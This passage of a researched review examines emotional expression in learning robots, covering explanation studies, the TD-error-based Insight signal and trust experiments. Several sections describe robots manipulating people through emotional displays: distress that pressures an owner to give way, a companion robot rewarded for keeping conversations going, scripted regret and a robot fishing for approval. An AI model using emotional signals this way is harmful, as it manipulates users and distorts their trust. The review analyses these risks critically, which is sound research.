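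*Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2019) then tested such explanations outside the laboratory. For two and a half to three months, 48 Dutch and Italian children with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 14, used an app in which a virtual robot offered quizzes, tips and suggested tasks. The children alternated between three versions. One gave no explanations, one used phrases such as "I want you to learn" (for example, how to recognise low blood sugar), and one used "It would make me happy if you learn" instead.

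Unlike the robot-teaching experiments, this one compared emotional and unemotional messages with the same content. The children followed 7 per cent of suggestions with the plain explanation, 11 per cent with the emotional one and 23 per cent with no explanation. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant (p = .62). When the two were combined, children followed suggestions less often with an explanation than without one (p = .011), though this comparison included only 15 children. Explanations made no significant difference to how long children played the quiz or how many extra tips they requested. Hardly any children asked for explanations, and only three requested both kinds.

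The researchers suggest that the children may not have read the longer messages, may have thought they already knew the material, or may have become stubborn. The first suggestion fits the data poorly. The recommended task was always at the top of a list of four, so a child who ignored the message and picked at random would choose it 25 per cent of the time. The children chose it 23 per cent of the time without explanations, but only 9 per cent of the time with them. The explanations seem to have put the children off, or made them close the screen.

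The experiment measured motivation, and a child who understands why the robot suggests a quiz may still not want to do one. The happiness was also scripted. The app inserted the word without computing any emotion, so the agent had no emotion for the children to understand better. The first proposition Kaptein defended with his thesis is that robots "must be able to use emotion words" in explanations. His results show that people use such words themselves, but not that they benefit when a robot uses them.

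### What people infer without emotional cues

To know whether emotion improves understanding, researchers first need to know what people understand without it. Hilpert and colleagues began the 2025 study by interviewing nine people, who watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake and said aloud what they thought was going on in its "brain". Their comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decisions and how it learned. Remarks about feelings were too rare to form a theme.

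When people see a learner with no emotional expression, they talk mostly about what it wants, knows and decides, which is awkward for the idea that emotion is a natural language for learning. They may talk about emotion more readily when the agent has a face, but a joyful smile would show that things were going better than expected, which would not correct the mistakes people made here. One person inferred that the agent was trying to cross as safely as possible, although safety played no part in its reward. Another thought its moves followed a system of one down and one right, then two down and one right.

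In the larger online study, 34 people gave 816 written answers, which the researchers sorted into four sub-themes under each theme, including "Absence of Learning". Comments that the robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last videos, so watching for longer corrected some misunderstandings. People rated all four themes as relevant, but the questionnaire had asked about each theme by name, so this is weak evidence that they think in those terms unprompted. A single investigator did the main coding of the interviews, and senior colleagues reviewed the scheme.

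### Insight

The most recent proposal, *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), starts from these misunderstandings and sets five criteria for an artificial emotional signal. The signal should address a misunderstanding that teachers actually have (relevance), correspond to something people grasp intuitively (interpretability) and reflect the real learning process (faithfulness). It should also work over short and long periods (scalability) and use quantities that most reinforcement learning (RL) methods already compute (generalizability).

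For relevance, they went back to the 816 answers. Besides mistaking exploration for a failure to learn, people overlooked gradual progress. One thought that the robot's knowledge had vanished when it made another error, and another put a success down to an accidental movement. The researchers designed Insight to correct such misreadings. Its formula, with δ for the TD error and N for the number of recent steps, is:

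Insight at step t = (|δ(t−1)| + |δ(t−2)| + … + |δ(t−N)|) ÷ N

Suppose an untrained cleaning robot crosses two empty tiles, cleans some dirt for a reward of 0.5, crosses another empty tile and breaks a vase for a reward of −1. Its TD errors are 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and −1. With N = 5, Insight is the average of their absolute values, 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3. If the errors kept their signs, the dirt and the vase would partly cancel out, and the average would be −0.1.

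Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens simulated this robot on an eight-by-eight grid of tiles with two patches of dirt, several vases and an exit with a reward of 1. They ran 300 attempts five times, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. At first, Insight jumped whenever the robot met a reward or a penalty. Later the peak moved back from the exit towards the start, because value spreads back one step at a time. The first arrival at the exit raises the value of the final move from 0 to 0.1. On the next attempt, the move before it has a TD error of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, although that tile has no reward or penalty.

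The signal therefore continued in shrinking waves after the robot's behaviour had settled. This accurately reflects the algorithm, since the robot is still learning, but it may be harder to interpret. A teacher would see the robot show an "aha" moment on a bare patch of floor, on a route it already follows perfectly, and might reasonably look for something there. Late in training, however, Insight rose mainly when the robot left its usual route to explore. That could help a teacher recognise exploration, which joy and distress do not reliably show.

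The strong signal at the vases lasted to the end of training. The researchers compare this to trauma, but warn against taking the word literally. The signal lasted because the robot avoided the vases, which left few encounters to reduce the error there. With a learning rate of 0.1, each encounter removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 50 arrivals at the exit by the same move, the error has fallen from 1 to about 0.005, while a robot that has hit a vase only once still has an error of 0.9 the next time.

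A more serious problem arises when outcomes are random, because Insight measures surprise, which indicates learning only while the robot can still learn from it. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, the TD errors stay at about 1.35 and −1.35 however long the robot practises. If the robot kept repeating that action, Insight would stay near 1.35 even with nothing left to learn, and the robot would still appear to the teacher to be making discoveries.

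The simulation tests the signal's faithfulness. Testing its interpretability requires people, and no human teacher has yet used it. Building on the 2025 study, researchers could show people the same videos with and without Insight and count how many still say that the robot isn't learning. Since Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens describe Insight as essentially the TD signal packaged for people, a third group should see that signal as a plain moving bar.

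## When emotional display misleads, and what trust it earns

A teacher can read a robot's expression correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The expression may not match any internal state of the robot. It may match a real internal state but suggest that the robot has feelings, or that it is about to act when it isn't. It may also be accurate and still pressure the user into giving in to the robot. Broekens and his co-authors have written about most of these problems, but they haven't discussed them as a group.

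### Four ways to mislead

The simplest kind of misleading display is a scripted one. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) programmed a humanoid robot called BERT2 to drop an egg, look sad and say "I'm sorry". The regret it displayed corresponded to nothing in the robot. Broekens wants to avoid this kind of display. In the ethics statement of *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues contrast their signal, which the robot computes from its temporal difference (TD) errors, with a "superficial 'black box' display".

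Even when a robot's expression reflects its learning, it can suggest that the robot feels something. Hilpert and colleagues warn that users may see the robot as "more sentient or capable than it truly is". These are separate mistakes, since someone may pity a robot without overrating its skill, or take its display of joy as a sign of mastery without believing that it feels anything.

Broekens denies that robots feel, but some of his writing encourages the impression that they do. Broekens and Chetouani tell one version of their bedroom story in the robot's voice ("I express this positive TD error as joy") and refer to emotions "felt" by the robot, though they put the word in quotation marks. On his homepage, Broekens says robots should express emotions "so that humans can identify with them", which is a different aim from helping people understand them. People may also see emotions that the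 robot isn't expressing. One man who refused BERT2 a job thought its face looked sad, although the researchers had programmed no reaction.

In animals, fear comes with a change in behaviour that steers them away from danger, so Broekens and Chetouani expect a user who sees a robot display fear to assume that it will "do something about it". But the robot may not, because although its emotion can alter its rewards, inputs, learning settings or choice of action, it can also have no effect beyond the display. Similarly, a user who gets angry may expect the robot to look guilty. Broekens and Chetouani treat these mismatches as limits on transparency and do not call them deception.

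A robot can show fear of a route and still be right to take it. Suppose a short route past the stairs earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise, while a safe route always earns 0.5. The short route is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so a robot that has learned both routes will take it. In the model that Moerland, Broekens and Jonker built, fear comes from the worst simulated future, which here has a TD error of −2 − 0.7 = −2.7. The robot would therefore show fear while still taking the short route.

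Hilpert and colleagues also warn that a robot could manipulate its teachers into giving more feedback "through signals that mimic distress or satisfaction". "Mimic" implies that the signals are false, but a robot can also manipulate people with true signals.

### Is a faithful signal enough?

Hilpert and colleagues address each risk with one of their design criteria. They rely on faithfulness to the real learning process to prevent deception and over-trust, and on relevance to teaching to prevent manipulation. They also recognise that neurodivergent people and people from different cultures may read an "aha" moment differently, and they call for studies with more varied users.

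Relevance is useful advice for designers who want to help teachers, but it does not restrain those who want to hold teachers' attention. Faithfulness rules out scripted regret, but it does not stop people from seeing feelings in the robot. It may even give them a better reason to, because the signal reflects something that affects what the robot does next.

The signal is also supposed to work because people treat robots somewhat like people. Hilpert and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an empty corner because it once hit an obstacle there. They suggest that thinking of this as "trauma" could help a teacher trace the cause. It could equally lead the teacher to comfort the robot instead of showing it that the corner is now clear.

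Faithfulness also has a weakness, because Insight does not fade when rewards are random. Suppose pressing a button ends the task and gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the robot's value for the button has settled at the average, 0. The absolute TD error is still 1 at every press, so Insight stays at 1, and a teacher who waits for it to fade before deciding whether to step in will never reach a decision.

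This happens because a TD error is not a learning update. The update is the error multiplied by the learning rate. If the designer has reduced the learning rate to 0.001, each press changes the robot's value by only about 0.001, but Insight still shows 1. Displaying the update would fix that case, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the value would keep moving up and down by about 0.1 without becoming more accurate.

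A better signal might average the errors for each action separately and keep their signs, so that good and bad surprises cancel out. After 100 presses, the average would typically be about 0.1 away from zero. But the robot would need many attempts to produce such an average, so the signal could no longer mark a sudden discovery.

A better formula would not solve the problem in the bedroom example, where the robot shows distress as its owner steers it away, and the owner eventually lets go. Broekens and Chetouani count this as a success because the owner has realised that the robot is still exploring. But if the owner wanted the robot out because a baby was asleep, the robot's distress would be just as accurate, and the owner might still give way. A TD error measures how things are going by the robot's own reward, which does not depend on the baby.

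Giving way also makes the next refusal harder. Suppose getting back into the bedroom is worth 1 to the robot and being kept out is worth 0. If the owner gives way four times out of five, the robot learns to value pushing back at 0.8, and a refusal then produces a TD error of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If the owner gives way only once in five times, a refusal produces −0.2. Each refusal by the more indulgent owner therefore causes four times as much distress, and that distress accurately reflects the robot's learning.

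A manufacturer could exploit this without faking anything. If a companion robot were rewarded for every minute of conversation, it would show distress whenever its owner ended one sooner than it predicted. To judge whether the display is manipulative, a user would have to know what the robot is rewarded for, which its face does not show.

### The EU AI Act and chatbots

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education and at work, except for medical and safety purposes. Leiden University's *Robots & Emotions, are we moving from AI to EI?* lists the Act among the topics of Broekens's episode of the podcast *Computers don't byte*. The ban does not cover machines that display artificial emotions. In a school or factory, it could therefore prevent a robot from learning from a user's frown, the second part of Broekens and Chetouani's proposal, but not from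 smiling. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. That could apply to an emotional display in a serious case, but probably not to one that sways a user's decision about a bedroom.

Language models have made it much easier to produce convincing displays of emotion that have nothing to do with a robot's learning. In *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*, Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate 120 short descriptions of situations, such as losing one's notes before a presentation, for how pleasant and arousing each situation was and how much control the person had. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.95 for pleasantness, 0.82 for arousal and 0.82 for control, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a pilot test on 20 situations, the correlation for control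 was −0.39 until the researchers explained that they meant the control felt by the main person in the situation.

Broekens and colleagues also turned part of the OCC appraisal scheme into a prompt that ChatGPT could use to work out basic emotions from descriptions of events. They see potential in this for simulating emotion in social robots. Such a robot could show a fitting emotion in almost any situation. But the emotion would come from a description of the situation, so a teacher could not use it to find out what the robot had learned.

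Broekens does not appear to have taken a public position on whether chatbots should talk as if they had feelings. His ChatGPT experiments test how well a model handles emotion in text. His theory would not be easy to apply either, because a chatbot that does not learn during a conversation has no learning update to express.

### Liking, trust and justified trust

Transparency, liking and trust are distinct, though studies of expressive robots often treat them as if they always occurred together. Transparency is the degree to which a person can tell what the robot is doing and why. Trust is willingness to rely on the robot, and it is justified only if the robot is reliable enough. People can like a robot they would never rely on, and a transparent robot may give them good reason to distrust it.

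Broekens and Chetouani cite *Believing in BERT* to show that transparency through emotion matters to users. In this experiment, 21 people pretended to make an omelette with three versions of BERT2, which handed them polystyrene eggs. One version was silent and made no mistakes. Another was silent but dropped an egg, then tried a different way of handing it over. The expressive version made the same mistake, but it spoke to the person, asking whether they were ready and apologising with a sad face. It took about 50 per cent longer than the others. Fifteen people chose it for the job of kitchen assistant, and the other six chose the version that made no mistakes.

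People preferred the expressive robot but did not trust it significantly more than the faultless one. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average trust rating was 2.66 for the expressive robot and 2.57 for the faultless one. The silent robot that dropped an egg scored only 2.00. The expressive robot also dropped an egg, so its expression seems to have restored the trust lost through the mistake.

That may be over-trust, but some of the extra trust may have been deserved. The expressive robot warned people that it was about to try something different, and one participant said its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". The robot's speech and face changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much emotion contributed. This makes it weaker evidence for emotional transparency than Broekens and Chetouani suggest.

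After its task, the expressive robot asked participants whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. One woman said yes, then chose the faultless robot in the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad. Hamacher and colleagues worry about people giving such polite answers to a robot that checks whether an elderly person has taken their medicine. Polite answers would also be a problem for Broekens's learning robots, because a robot that treated the woman's "yes" as a reward would learn that dropping eggs is acceptable.

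A master's thesis from Delft, *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork* (Wang, 2024), compares emotional and unemotional messages more directly. In the study, 62 people had five minutes to rescue victims in a computer game with the help of a software agent. The agent added emotion to its explanations for only one group, using words and a picture of a robot's face. The table gives the average for each group. The first four measures are scores out of 5, and team performance combines points with speed.

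| Measure | With emotion | Without emotion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 4.27 | 3.52 | < .01 |
| Seeming alive | 3.72 | 2.93 | < .01 |
| Seeming human | 3.44 | 2.63 | < .01 |
| Trust | 3.93 | 3.65 | .15 |
| Messages sent to the agent | 15.1 | 12.1 | .019 |
| Team performance | 70.7 | 57.3 | .086 |

Emotion clearly made people like the agent more, but the difference in trust may be due to chance. People also sent more messages to the emotional agent, and those who sent more messages performed better. Wang suggests that this partly reflects the game's design, because the agent carried out more tasks when it received more instructions.

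Wang also reports that people trusted the agent less the more human it seemed, but only in a statistical model that holds constant how much they liked it and how alive it seemed. Without those controls, people who saw the agent as more human tended to trust it more. Wang acknowledges that the three scales overlap and may all measure one general impression, in which case the negative result means little. Some participants, however, saw the agent as a tool and thought emotional explanations from it were, in Wang's words, "somewhat deceiving". Their objection was reasonable, since the agent's emotional messages were scripted.

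In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an expressive robot keeps making mistakes, which neither earlier experiment shows. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and for the others it stayed still.

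After two smooth sessions, Pepper began to interrupt the men, make irrelevant remarks and defend its advice with bad reasoning. In one task, it argued about which object would be most useful on a desert island. Once the errors began, the men changed their minds to agree with it less than half as often.

The researchers and their universities disagree about whether expression made the loss of trust worse. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive robot. Drexel says reported trust dropped sharply with both robots, but that the drop carried through to people's decisions only with the expressive one. Four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors reduced both trust and influence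 whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expression changed how people's brains responded. In all three accounts, expression did not protect an unreliable robot from losing trust, but the evidence that it made trust fall further is weaker.

The claim that people became suspicious rests largely on measurements of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding. The more oxytocin the men had while the expressive robot was making errors, the less they trusted it. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the hormone reflected suspicion, but they infer this from a correlation. The errors also always came in the last session, when the men may have been tired or bored. Further analyses that varied the order gave only "small, directionally consistent support".

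Perhaps expression helped BERT2 but not Pepper because BERT2's sad face and apology acknowledged its mistake. Pepper's nods and gestures had nothing to do with whether its advice was any good. If so, this favours Broekens's proposal, because an expression based on TD errors would change when things went wrong. But the experiments differ in many other ways. For instance, Pepper was rude as well as wrong, and BERT2 made only one mistake.

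Ewart de Visser, one of the Pepper researchers, says in George Mason's account that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". By that standard, the men who stopped following Pepper's illogical advice were right, and the robot's loss of influence was good for them.

Researchers could test Broekens's proposal in the same way. One group could get 20 suggestions, ten good and ten bad, from a robot that shows hope or fear based on its own predictions. A second group could get the same suggestions from a robot with a blank face. If people accepted nine good suggestions and three bad ones from the expressive robot, but six of each from the blank-faced one, the expressions would have helped them decide when to trust the robot. If they accepted nine of each from the expressive robot, the expressions would only have made them trust it more.
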